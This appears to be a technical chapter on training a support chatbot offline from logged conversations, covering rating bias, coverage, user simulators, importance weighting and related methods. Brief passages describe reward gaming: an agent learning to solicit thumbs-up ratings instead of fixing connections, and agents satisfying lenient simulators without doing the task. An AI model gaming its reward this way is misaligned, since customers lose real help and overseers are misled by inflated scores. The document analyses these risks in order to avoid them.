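Sampling settings change the probability of choosing each token. Suppose a model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens, it will choose them with probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31. A company that saved the model but did not record the temperature would compute the wrong importance weights.

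Old logs with nothing but text are still useful, because the reward model can score their responses.

### When only some customers leave ratings

About one in fifty of the company's customers rated their chats, and those who did may not be typical. Suppose 8,000 out of 10,000 customers were satisfied, and 1% of satisfied customers and 6% of dissatisfied ones left a rating. The company would receive 80 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down, so only 40% of the ratings would be positive even though 80% of customers were satisfied.

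Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because whether a rating exists depends on what it would have been. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system in which 34% of responses were good according to the ratings, but 83% according to the corrected estimate. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) found the opposite bias in a customer-service chat system, where ratings were skewed towards the positive, partly because of under-reporting.

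A reward model trained on biased ratings can still rank responses correctly. With the response rates above, the odds that a rating is positive are one sixth of the odds that a customer is satisfied. If one response satisfies 90% of customers and another response to the same history satisfies 80%, their ratings will be 60% and 40% positive, which is too low for both but in the right order.

The order can change if a response affects who rates it. Suppose the weaker response ends by asking for a thumbs-up, and this raises the share of satisfied customers who rate it from 1% to 3%. Then 67% of its ratings are positive, and it ranks above the better response. An agent trained on this reward model could learn to ask for ratings instead of fixing connections.

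Signals such as hearts or copied text are also hard to interpret because most users give none. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that the lack of a signal does not mean the user disliked the response. People often copy a good answer to a factual question into a document, but they rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, even if they enjoyed it. A model that treats every uncopied response as bad will therefore underrate casual conversation.

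One correction is to group the chats by topic and weight each topic's average rating by the topic's share of all chats. Suppose technical faults make up 30% of the chats but 70% of the ratings. Suppose also that 40% of the ratings for faults are positive, compared with 90% for everything else. The plain average is 55% positive, and the reweighted average is 75%. This works only if, within each topic, satisfied and dissatisfied customers are equally likely to leave a rating.

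Morandi and Viswanathan relax that assumption by letting the two response rates differ, but then the ratings alone can't determine quality. The 80 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down could also have come from a chatbot that satisfies 40% of customers, if 2% of satisfied and dissatisfied customers alike leave a rating. In tests with simulated ratings, their method came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true quality with rough prior knowledge about how often each kind of rating arrives. Without that knowledge, similar methods missed by 22 to 33 points, and the uncorrected average missed by 25 to 43. The company can avoid guessing by paying people to judge a random sample of its unrated chats.

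### Coverage

Suppose 10,000 of the recorded chats begin with a dead connection, and the old chatbot asked about the red light with a probability of 0.001. The company would have about ten examples of the question. If the question led to a solution in half of them, the margin of error on that success rate would be about 31 percentage points. With a probability of 0.05, there would be about 500 examples and a margin of about four points. If the old chatbot always recommended a restart, the archive would contain no evidence about how well the question works.

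This is common because companies want to give every user the best response they have. Lawrence (2017) notes in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* that commercial translation services mostly avoid trying alternatives, since doing so would show people inferior translations. Their logs therefore come from a nearly deterministic policy, one that almost always gives the same output for the same input.

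Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, give coverage a precise definition. They compare a good policy $\pi^*$ with the policy $\pi_{\text{data}}$ that supplies the training conversations:

$$C_{\text{history}} = \max_{h}\frac{d^{*}(h)}{d_{\text{data}}(h)}, \qquad C_{\text{response}} = \max_{h,y}\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid h)}$$

Here $d^*(h)$ and $d_{\text{data}}(h)$ are the probabilities of reaching history $h$ under each policy. If a good agent would ask about the light 90% of the time and the old chatbot asked 1% of the time, $C_{\text{response}}$ is at least 90. If the old chatbot never asked, $C_{\text{response}}$ is infinite. Gao and colleagues prove that their training method can match any policy for which both numbers are finite, but the method's possible error grows with the square root of the two numbers' product.

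Nearly deterministic logs can still be useful for training. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (2017) trained translation systems on such logs, with simulated feedback, and improved them by up to 2 points of BLEU, a 100-point measure of word overlap with a reference text. Kreutzer and colleagues explain that different outputs share words, so a system can learn in which contexts a word earns a high reward. With many chats, a support agent could similarly learn that restarts help when every light is off and rarely help when one is red, but it couldn't learn the value of a question that nobody asked in those chats.

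Kreutzer and colleagues also suggest training a model to estimate rewards for outputs missing from the log, though they warn that nobody had yet measured how much bias such estimates introduce. The company's frozen reward model can provide these estimates. A more direct remedy is to have the live chatbot choose at random between two sensible responses in a small share of chats, and to record the probability of each.

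The company can also improve its coverage by choosing carefully from the chats it already has. Nie and colleagues removed near-duplicate prompts, made at least 10% of their samples the first turn of a conversation, and capped each character's share at 3%. They also balanced languages, users' goals and conversation lengths. A similar cap could stop one big outage from filling the company's training data with identical complaints.

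### Adding better responses to old conversations

If the archive contains no good response to a situation, a language model can write one. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, based their method on the observation that it is easier to spot a mistake after seeing how the other person reacted. The method has four steps:

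1. GPT-3.5 reads a complete conversation and picks three places where the agent could have said something better. It writes a replacement for each, and the program chooses one at random.
2. A language model fine-tuned on the original conversations continues from the replacement to the end, writing both sides.
3. Another language model, given examples of scored conversations, assigns the new conversation a reward.
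4. The agent learns from the old and new conversations together, using an offline method that estimates the return of each token.

The tests used two datasets of conversations between people. The first has 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to persuade the other to donate as much as $2 to Save the Children. The second has 1,053 in which one person offered emotional support to someone with a personal problem. The additions brought each dataset to five times its original size.

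In the persuasion task, each agent had 400 conversations with simulated donors, half of whom were designed to be unfriendly or sceptical. The agent trained with the full method raised an average of $0.85. An agent trained by the same offline method on conversations that GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch raised $0.64, and an agent that only imitated the best quarter of the regenerated conversations raised $0.51. The regenerated conversations and the reinforcement learning therefore both seem to have helped.

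The results with real people are much weaker evidence. Fifteen users gave the full method an average of $0.57, and the two best alternatives $0.52 and $0.51. With a standard deviation of $0.75, differences of a few cents mean very little. In the counselling task, also with 15 users, the full method reduced negative emotion by 1.7 points on a five-point scale, and the best alternative reduced it by 1.4. The difference in helpfulness was clearer, at 4.2 against 3.4 out of 5.

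The invented continuations need to be realistic. Hong and colleagues found that language models without fine-tuning wrote people who were too agreeable and too formal, which made the new responses look more successful than they were. They therefore trained a separate model on the worst quarter of the conversations and sometimes used it to write the continuation. The broadband company would also have to account for physical facts, because its customers' answers depend on them. If the model replaces a restart with a question about the red light, it also has to invent the colour of the light and the state of the line.

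### How histories drift

The new agent's own responses will gradually lead it away from the recorded histories. Suppose it has a 5% chance at each turn of moving the conversation outside the range of its training data, and that no conversation returns. Then $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of ten-turn conversations will stay within that range throughout, and about 40% will leave it. The share that leaves is about 23% for five turns and 64% for twenty.

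Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a more general result. Let $\varepsilon_t$ measure how much the new policy's responses at turn $t$ differ from the old policy's on the old policy's histories, and let $\Delta_t$ measure how much the two policies' histories differ. Both are sums of absolute differences in probability. The histories at the next turn can differ by no more than the current histories and responses do together, so

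$$\Delta_{t+1} \le \Delta_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Adding this up over a conversation of $H$ turns, numbered from 0, limits how far apart the two policies' expected returns can be:

$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}})| \le R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\,\varepsilon_t$$

Here $J$ is the expected return without a KL penalty, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per turn. In a ten-turn conversation, a change in the first response counts ten times as much as an equal change in the last one, because it can affect every later turn. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the same at every turn, the bound grows with the square of the conversation's length, like the bound on imitation errors that Levine and colleagues describe.

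The formula limits how much the return can change in either direction, so it applies equally to a new agent that is better than the old one. It therefore does not prove that errors compound when an agent trains on recorded histories, although Wang and colleagues take it as proof. Experiments are needed to show whether unfamiliar histories do any harm in practice.

### Training on the agent's own histories

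Gao and colleagues ran one such experiment with a method called REFUEL, in which the agent creates the histories it learns from. The agent holds a conversation with a simulated user. The program then returns to a randomly chosen turn, where the agent writes a second response and the conversation runs to its end again. A frozen reward model scores both complete conversations, $\tau$ and $\tau'$. Because they are identical up to the chosen turn, the difference between their scores is an unbiased estimate of how much more return the first response $y$ brings than the second response $y'$. Training minimises

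$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(y'\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid h)}\right] - \big[r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big]\right)^2$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the agent that held the conversations, and $\eta$ sets how far the policy moves. If the two conversations score 0.8 and 0.3 and $\eta$ is 1, the loss is zero when the odds of the first response against the second have risen by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. The agent makes many updates on one large batch of conversations before it generates the next, so training is semi-online.

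The agent was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model played the user. GPT-4 compared the trained agent's responses with the original model's in 500 test conversations. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained agent's responses. All five versions use the same kind of loss, and the last row is REFUEL after two rounds.

| Histories | Responses | Turns trained | Win rate at turn 1 | Win rate at turn 5 | Average over five turns |
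|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Recorded | Last only | 51.6% | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| Recorded | New | Last only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| New | New | Last only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Recorded | New | Any | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| New | New | Any | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

The three agents trained on recorded histories did worse at turn 5 than at turn 1, while the two trained on their own histories did better. A shift in histories would produce this pattern, but the differences are modest. The agents in the last two rows differ only in the histories they were trained on, and their win rates at turn 5 are four points apart, each with a margin of error of about four points.

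Gao and colleagues also ran a version without a simulated user, in which the agent answered a fixed list of questions taken from recorded conversations. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons on one dataset, and the best alternative trained on recorded histories won 79.6%. On another dataset the figures were 79.6% and 70.4%. REFUEL's advantage therefore does not depend entirely on the simulator, although the questions in this version did not change in response to the agent's answers.

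Wang and colleagues compared recorded and self-generated histories on two tasks, tutoring a student through hard mathematics problems and editing a document with a user. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with the same algorithm each time. In mathematics, the final answer was correct in 82.3% of conversations before training, 85.0% after training on recorded histories and 89.3% after training with a simulated student. The simulated student was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model instructed to act as one.

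In document editing, training with a simulated user lowered the BLEU score from 32.2 to 26.1, while training with recorded histories raised it to 33.8. Wang and colleagues argue that such simulators accept flawed work too readily, so the agent learns to satisfy the simulator without doing the task well. After they fine-tuned the simulator on example conversations, the agent trained with it reached 91.5% in mathematics and a BLEU score of 34.6 in editing. The difference between 34.6 and the 33.8 from recorded histories is within run-to-run variation.

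The paper describes the fine-tuning as aligning the simulator with human behaviour, but the example conversations came from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model playing the user. The same model played the user in every test and judged the mathematics answers. The experiment therefore shows that agents benefit from practising with a simulator that resembles the one used in the test, but it doesn't show how they would do with people.

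### When the simulator differs from the customers

A simulated user can also introduce a shift. Wang and colleagues prove a second bound of the same form as the first, but with the difference between simulated and real users' replies in place of the difference between the two policies. Small errors in the simulator can therefore add up over a conversation, just as small changes in the agent can.

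Such errors are common. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people, whose judgements were nuanced. More generally capable models were not reliably more realistic simulators.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much this matters to real users. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant in the same way but with different simulated users. One simulator was a language model instructed to role-play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on user messages from WildChat. Then 283 participants held writing conversations of at least five turns, each time choosing the better of two assistants' responses shown side by side.

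The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator showed no measurable improvement, winning 50.6% of comparisons with its untrained version. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained version and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

With its own training simulator, the role-play assistant scored 88.5 out of 100, and the other assistant scored 88.7 with that same simulator. With the fine-tuned simulator, they scored 72.9 and 82.5 respectively. A developer who tests an agent only with its training simulator would miss this difference. The broadband company could train a second simulator on a separate set of chats and keep it for testing.

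Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator, by having it write single responses to recorded human conversations. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, it won 57% to 63% of comparisons against assistants trained with three kinds of role-playing simulator, and 49.3% against the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench favours this approach because it also tests single responses to recorded conversations. In full conversations with five different simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the one trained on recorded conversations. The human participants did not try the assistant trained on recorded conversations.

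Recorded histories are therefore a better starting point for the company than a role-playing simulator, even though they will come to differ from what the new agent encounters. A simulator becomes a stronger option if the company fine-tunes it on the customers' messages in its two million chats. Suh and colleagues found that a larger model helped when they fine-tuned it on human messages, but not when it only played a role. They also suggest starting simulated conversations from real histories and continuing them for only a few turns, which limits how far the simulator's errors can spread.

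Even a fine-tuned simulator is trained only on customers' replies to the old chatbot. If that chatbot rarely asked about red lights, the archive contains few customer answers about them, and the simulator's answers will be guesses. The company can collect real answers by releasing the new agent to a small group of customers and adding their conversations, which include the new agent's own responses, to the archive.

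## Updating the policy by reweighting recorded responses

The broadband company now has a frozen reward model and an archive of responses for it to score. The company can't simply average the scores, because the old chatbot determined which responses are in the archive and how often they appear. One solution is to weight each response to correct for the difference between how likely the old chatbot and the new agent are to give it. Other methods use the rewards as weights or targets, so they don't need the old chatbot's probabilities.

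### The importance-weighted gradient

Without the KL penalty, the policy's expected reward for one history $h$ is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid h)\,r(h,y)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. Each update moves $\theta$ along the gradient $\nabla J$, the direction in which $J$ rises fastest. The reward model is frozen, so $r$ does not depend on $\theta$, and only the probabilities have a gradient:

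$$\nabla J = \sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid h)\,r(h,y)$$

Nobody can add up a sum over every possible response. But the gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$, so $\nabla\pi$ equals $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. This turns the sum into an average over the policy's own responses, which developers can estimate by sampling:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(h,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid h)\big]$$

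REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, uses this estimate. The company's records come from the old chatbot's policy $\mu$ instead, so it multiplies and divides by $\mu$:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w\,r(h,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid h)\big], \qquad w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid h)}{\mu(y\mid h)}$$

The ratio $w$ is the importance weight. The formula is exact as long as $\mu$ gives nonzero probability to every response that $\pi_\theta$ might produce. The company can score each record once and store $r$, but it has to recompute $w$ as the policy changes. To include the KL penalty, it replaces $r$ with $r - \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This penalized reward also changes with the policy.

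Suppose a customer's connection is dead and there are three possible responses:

| Response | Old probability | New probability | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommend a restart | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B: ask about the cable | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |
| C: ask about the red light | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 |

The old chatbot's expected reward is $0.5\times1 + 0.3\times3 + 0.2\times4 = 2.2$. Multiplying each term by its weight gives $0.2 + 0.9 + 2.0 = 3.1$. This is the new policy's expected reward, even though every record came from the old chatbot.

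Leaving out the importance weights can reverse the update. If the policy has one adjustable score for each response, the correct gradient is +0.45 for C, −0.03 for B and −0.42 for A. Without weights it is −0.30 for C, +0.24 for B and +0.06 for A, so training would make C, the best response, less common. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) analyses this trade-off between variance and bias. Omitting the weights removes the variance that large weights cause, but it adds a bias that is zero for on-policy data and grows as the current policy moves away from the one that generated the responses.

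### Effective sample size

Weighted records carry less information than the same number of fresh ones, because a few large weights can dominate the average. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 100 records contain 50 of response A, 30 of B and 20 of C, the weights add up to 100 and their squares add up to 163. The effective sample size is $100^2/163$, or about 61. According to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), the gradient estimate then has roughly the same variance as an average over 61 on-policy responses.

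The weight of a whole conversation is the product of the weights of its turns. If ten independent turns are all like the example, the average squared weight is $1.63^{10}$, or about 132. Then 100 recorded conversations are worth $100/132$, or about 0.76, of a new one, so the company would need more than 100 to learn as much as it could from a single new conversation. In an actual batch, however, the formula never gives less than 1, since one record always counts as one.

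The same problem arises within a single response, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of the weight grows exponentially with the response's length. If the tokens are independent and the average squared weight per token is only 1.01, 100 responses of 200 tokens have an effective sample size of about 14. At 500 tokens, the effective sample size is less than one.

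The effective sample size can be high even when the archive doesn't cover the new policy. If the old chatbot had never asked about the red light, half of the new agent's responses would be missing from the archive, but the weights of the remaining records could still be fairly equal. The company should therefore also check that the average weight is close to 1. In this example, it would be 0.5.

### Reducing the variance

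The company can drop every weight except the current turn's. Each turn then keeps its effective sample size of 61 in 100, however long the conversation. But the earlier weights correct for how often the new agent would reach this history, and the later ones correct for what it would do next. Without them, the company learns how well a response works in the old chatbot's conversations, with the old chatbot continuing them. If the old chatbot asked about the red light but then ignored the answer, the question will look useless. If the reward model scores each response separately, the later turns don't matter, but the histories still come from the old chatbot.

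Developers face a similar choice when weighting tokens. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) compares three ratios. The ratio for the current token alone has low variance but omits the change in the probability of the preceding text, while the ratio for the full response has no bias but high variance. The paper proposes the third, which is the product of the token ratios up to and including the current token. GSPO uses the geometric mean of all the token ratios. For 100 tokens with a ratio of 1.02 each, the product is 7.2 but the mean is 1.02, so taking the mean nearly removes the correction.

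Normalising means dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. Suppose a batch contains one record of each response. Without normalising, the weighted average is $(0.4 + 3 + 10)/3 = 4.5$, which is more than the highest possible reward. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 3.9, gives 3.4. The normalised estimate is biased toward the unweighted average of the records, most strongly in small batches. With a single record, the normalised weight is always 1, so the reward is not corrected at all.

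Clipping, or truncation, puts an upper limit on the weights. The 2017 Alexa Prize chatbot used this method. With a limit of 1, the effective sample size in the example rises from 61 to 84, but the estimated reward falls from 3.1 to 1.9. This makes the new policy look worse than the old one, because clipping shrinks the weights of the responses the new policy favours most.

PPO, the method Malik and colleagues used to test reward models, clips differently. It stops learning from a good response once the response's weight exceeds $1+\epsilon$, and from a bad one once its weight drops below $1-\epsilon$. With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$ and 2.2 as the dividing line between good and bad, only response B would still contribute to the update. This keeps the policy near $\mu$, but it makes an old archive nearly useless after a few updates.

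A gentler option is to raise each weight to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) sets $\alpha$ separately for each group of responses to the same prompt, so that the effective sample size reaches a chosen target. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the three weights become 0.63, 1 and 1.58, and 100 records have an effective sample size of 87. Setting $\alpha = 0$ makes every weight 1, which removes the correction entirely.

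Developers also commonly subtract a baseline $b$, often the average reward, from each reward $r$. With exact weights this adds no bias, because the weighted average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is zero. If all rewards lie between 101 and 104, subtracting 102 makes the estimate far less noisy. But without exact weights, the choice of baseline changes which policy training produces.

### Why negative rewards can destabilise training

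Suppose the company drops the weights and gives good responses a reward of 1 and bad ones −1. Training then maximises the average of $r\log\pi_\theta(y\mid h)$ over the archive. For a good response, this term is at most zero, which it reaches when the response has probability 1. For a bad response, the term has no upper limit and rises by about 2.3 each time the response becomes ten times less likely, so training can keep lowering its probability indefinitely.

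On-policy learning avoids this because a policy that has almost stopped giving a response produces almost no examples of it to punish. An archive still contains the response on every pass. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the push against the response also doesn't weaken as its probability falls. For a choice among a fixed set of options, the strength of the push is proportional to one minus the option's current probability, a factor that rises from 0.9 at a probability of 0.1 to 0.999 at a probability of 0.001.

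Whether training settles depends on the balance between total positive and total negative reward in the archive. Suppose the agent can either ask about the light or recommend a restart, and asking accounts for 70% of the positive total and 20% of the negative total. If the negative total is a quarter of the positive one, the policy settles at $(0.7 - 0.25\times0.2)/0.75$, so it asks 87% of the time. It would ask only 70% of the time if it learned from good examples alone, so bad examples can be useful. If the negative total is half the positive one, the same formula gives 120%, which is impossible for a probability, so training never settles.

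Subtracting the average reward makes the two totals equal, and Huo and colleagues prove that the policy then generally drifts indefinitely. Without exact weights, a baseline that would otherwise be harmless can therefore destabilise training on recorded responses. Huo and colleagues find that even a weak pull toward a reference policy restores a stable point in this case. The remedy they propose leaves negative updates unchanged while the response is fairly likely, then shrinks them exponentially once its probability falls below a threshold.

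*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) lowers the baseline below the average reward, so that the positive weights add up to more than the negative ones. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains that this helps because lowering the baseline by a constant is the same as adding a second loss that trains the agent to imitate all of the older policy's responses, good and bad.

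### Tapered off-policy REINFORCE

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, treat good and bad examples differently. Their method, TOPR, gives every response with a positive reward a weight of 1, and every response with a negative reward its importance weight, capped at 1:

$$\nabla J_{\text{TOPR}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[c(y)\,r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big], \qquad c(y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r \ge 0\\ \min(\pi_\theta/\mu,\,1) & \text{if } r < 0\end{cases}$$

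If the old chatbot gave a bad response half the time and the new agent gives it 5% of the time, the weight is 0.1. The weight keeps falling as the response becomes less likely, so training doesn't push its probability down endlessly. A good response keeps its full weight even if the new agent rarely gives it. Ordinary importance weights would give it almost no weight, so the agent would be slow to learn it.

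Le Roux and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16 recorded solutions to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They used a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, with no KL penalty. REINFORCE without reweighting improved at first but then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions were degenerate. PPO made little progress because most recorded solutions soon fell outside its clipping range. TOPR performed best, and its results were substantially better with all the solutions than with only the correct ones.

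The cap matters less than this comparison suggests, because ordinary importance weights performed as well as TOPR in the default set-up, which limits the size of each update. But when Le Roux and colleagues loosened that limit and made 60% of the examples incorrect, ordinary weights raised the share of bad reasoning from 12% before training to 31% by the end, while TOPR still improved the model.

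In experiments, TOPR worked best when correct solutions supplied only 10% to 20% of the total reward, measured in absolute value. If half of the solutions in a dataset are correct, subtracting a baseline of 0.8 from rewards of 1 and −1 gives correct solutions 0.2 and incorrect ones −1.8, so correct solutions supply 10% of the total. Arnal and colleagues instead recommend emphasising good examples. The two results are compatible because Arnal and colleagues don't reduce the weights of unlikely bad responses, so they need another way to limit the influence of bad examples.

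The company would have to adapt TOPR, since its reward model doesn't label responses as correct or incorrect. If the company trained the reward model on comparisons, the scores have no natural zero, so it would have to decide which responses count as bad. Le Roux and colleagues also used only solutions generated by the model they were about to train, and they expect numerical difficulties with solutions from other sources.

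### Reward-weighted fine-tuning

If the company has lost the old chatbots' probabilities, it can't compute importance weights at all. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, avoid them with an inequality. For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Setting $u = \pi_\theta/\mu$, and assuming that no reward is negative,

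$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}\,r\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[r\log\pi_\theta\big] + C$$

The constant $C$ contains $\mu$ but not $\theta$, so we can ignore it during training. The rest is ordinary training on recorded responses, with each response's loss multiplied by its reward. In a conversation, every turn gets the whole conversation's reward. A company that rents a closed model can get the same effect by repeating examples. For a reward of 2.4, it would include the example twice and add a third copy with 40% probability.

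The bound is exact when the new policy equals the old one and becomes looser as they move apart. In the example with three responses, the new policy's true expected reward is 3.1, but the bound gives only 2.5. The policy that maximises the bound makes each response's probability proportional to $\mu r$, which gives 23% for A, 41% for B and 36% for C. Its expected reward is 2.9, compared with 2.2 for the old chatbot and 4 for always asking about the red light.

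Adding a constant to every reward also changes the result. If the reward model adds 10 to every score, the three probabilities become 45%, 32% and 23%, and the agent barely changes. This matters for reward models trained on comparisons, because their scores contain an arbitrary constant. Mukherjee and colleagues call their basic method Refit. Their second version, Swift, standardises the rewards of conversations with the same opening by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. But some rewards are then negative, so the lower bound no longer holds, and repeated passes over the data could cause the drift that Huo and colleagues describe.

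Mukherjee and colleagues converted six datasets of science and general knowledge questions, database queries and mathematics tutoring into three-turn conversations. In each conversation, a teacher asked an assistant to solve a problem, then to think harder, and then to give a final answer. The assistant was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and GPT-4o supplied the rewards. In separate tests on two of the datasets, the assistant could also ask clarifying questions.

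When the assistant wrote out its reasoning, accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, rose from 38% to 79% with Refit and 80% with Swift. Imitating only the highest-scoring conversations gave 70%, and DPO, which learns from preference pairs, gave 65%. Swift had the highest accuracy in seven of the twelve comparisons without clarifying questions. With clarifying questions, accuracy rose from 10% to 24–28% on one dataset and from 6% to 24–26% on the other.

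Training was supposed to increase reward, but in four of the fourteen comparisons, including both with clarifying questions, the untrained model earned a higher average reward than either trained version. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, accuracy rose from 28% to 71% with Refit, while the score GPT-4o gave for correctness fell from 6.6 to 6.4. Some of the improvement in accuracy may therefore come from stating answers in a form that the test could recognise. The evaluation did not include human judgements of the conversations.

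### Weights from returns

A high reward counts for more if the weight is exponential. Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, start from the best policy under the KL penalty, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)/Z$. They apply this formula to whole conversations $\tau$ with return $R(\tau)$. If the reference model produced the conversations, the importance weight that turns them into conversations from the best policy is

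$$w(\tau) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau)/\beta)}{Z(h)}, \qquad Z(h) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(R(\tau_k)/\beta)$$

where $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K$ are $K$ conversations with the same opening. This weight compares the reference model with the best policy instead of the current one, so it stays fixed during training. The company never needs to compute $\mu$, and adding a constant to every reward changes nothing.

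In the three-response example, with the old chatbot as the reference model and $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.15 for A, 1.10 for B and 2.98 for C. The resulting policy gives A 7% of the time, B 33% and C 60%, and 100 records have an effective sample size of 46. With $\beta = 0.1$, nearly all the weight falls on C, and the effective sample size drops to 20. Mu and colleagues also found that training became less stable when $\beta$ was too small.

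Models were trained with DRIFT on mathematics problems. The model had up to five attempts at each problem and received the message "Incorrect. Please think again." after every wrong answer. The return was higher when the model succeeded early and lower when it repeated answers. The table shows the share of test problems solved within five attempts, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks. UFO is a multi-turn method that generates new conversations throughout training.

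| Training | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| Imitation of five-turn conversations | 54.9% | 50.0% |
| UFO | 60.2% | 56.1% |
| DRIFT | 60.5% | 55.6% |

DRIFT matched online learning without generating new responses during training, but the task suits the method unusually well. Every attempt before the last was wrong, so Mu and colleagues trained only on the final response of each conversation, which worked better than training on all the responses. In a support chat, however, the question that solved the problem may come in the middle, and the final response may be a goodbye. Mu and colleagues leave open-ended dialogue and human preferences to future work.

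The company's archive also has only one response to most histories. With $K = 1$, the numerator equals $Z$, so every weight is 1 and DRIFT becomes plain imitation. To avoid this, the company would have to generate several conversations for each opening, which requires a simulated user.

### Removing the unknown constant

Taking the logarithm of the best policy's formula gives an equation that doesn't mention $\mu$:

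$$r(h,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid h)} = \beta\log Z(h)$$

The right-hand side is the same for every response to a history. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the left-hand side is 2.91 for A, B and C. The company can therefore train the policy until the left-hand side is equal for all recorded responses to a history, whoever wrote them.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, analyse updates that do this by using the group average of the left-hand side as the baseline. At the best policy, the left-hand side equals this average for every response, so the updates stop. They prove that a broad class of off-policy updates can stay at the best policy only by using the importance weight of the whole sequence or by combining a KL penalty with this kind of baseline. Other combinations, such as clipped weights without a KL penalty, may move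 the policy away from the best one after reaching it.

Using the group average as the baseline does not protect against poor coverage. Cao and colleagues prove a guarantee for it, but only when the data cover every policy the training might consider. Lowering the baseline slightly, as Arnal and colleagues do, leads to a guarantee that the agent will do nearly as well as any policy the data cover well.

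The equation holds only if each action has a fully predictable result. This is true when the agent adds a token to its response, but not when a customer replies. The left-hand side is then constant only on average, and training would generally not stop at the best policy. The company should therefore apply these methods to single responses to recorded histories. If it wants the reward to reflect the rest of the conversation, the reward model has to predict how the conversation will go.

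#### Pairs ranked by the reward model

With two responses to the same history, subtracting one equation from the other removes $Z$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, puts the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. For a better response $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid h)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid h)}\right)$$

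where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. People usually choose the better response, but a frozen reward model can do it instead. The company could score the archived response and a newly generated one, or generate six and pair the best with the worst.

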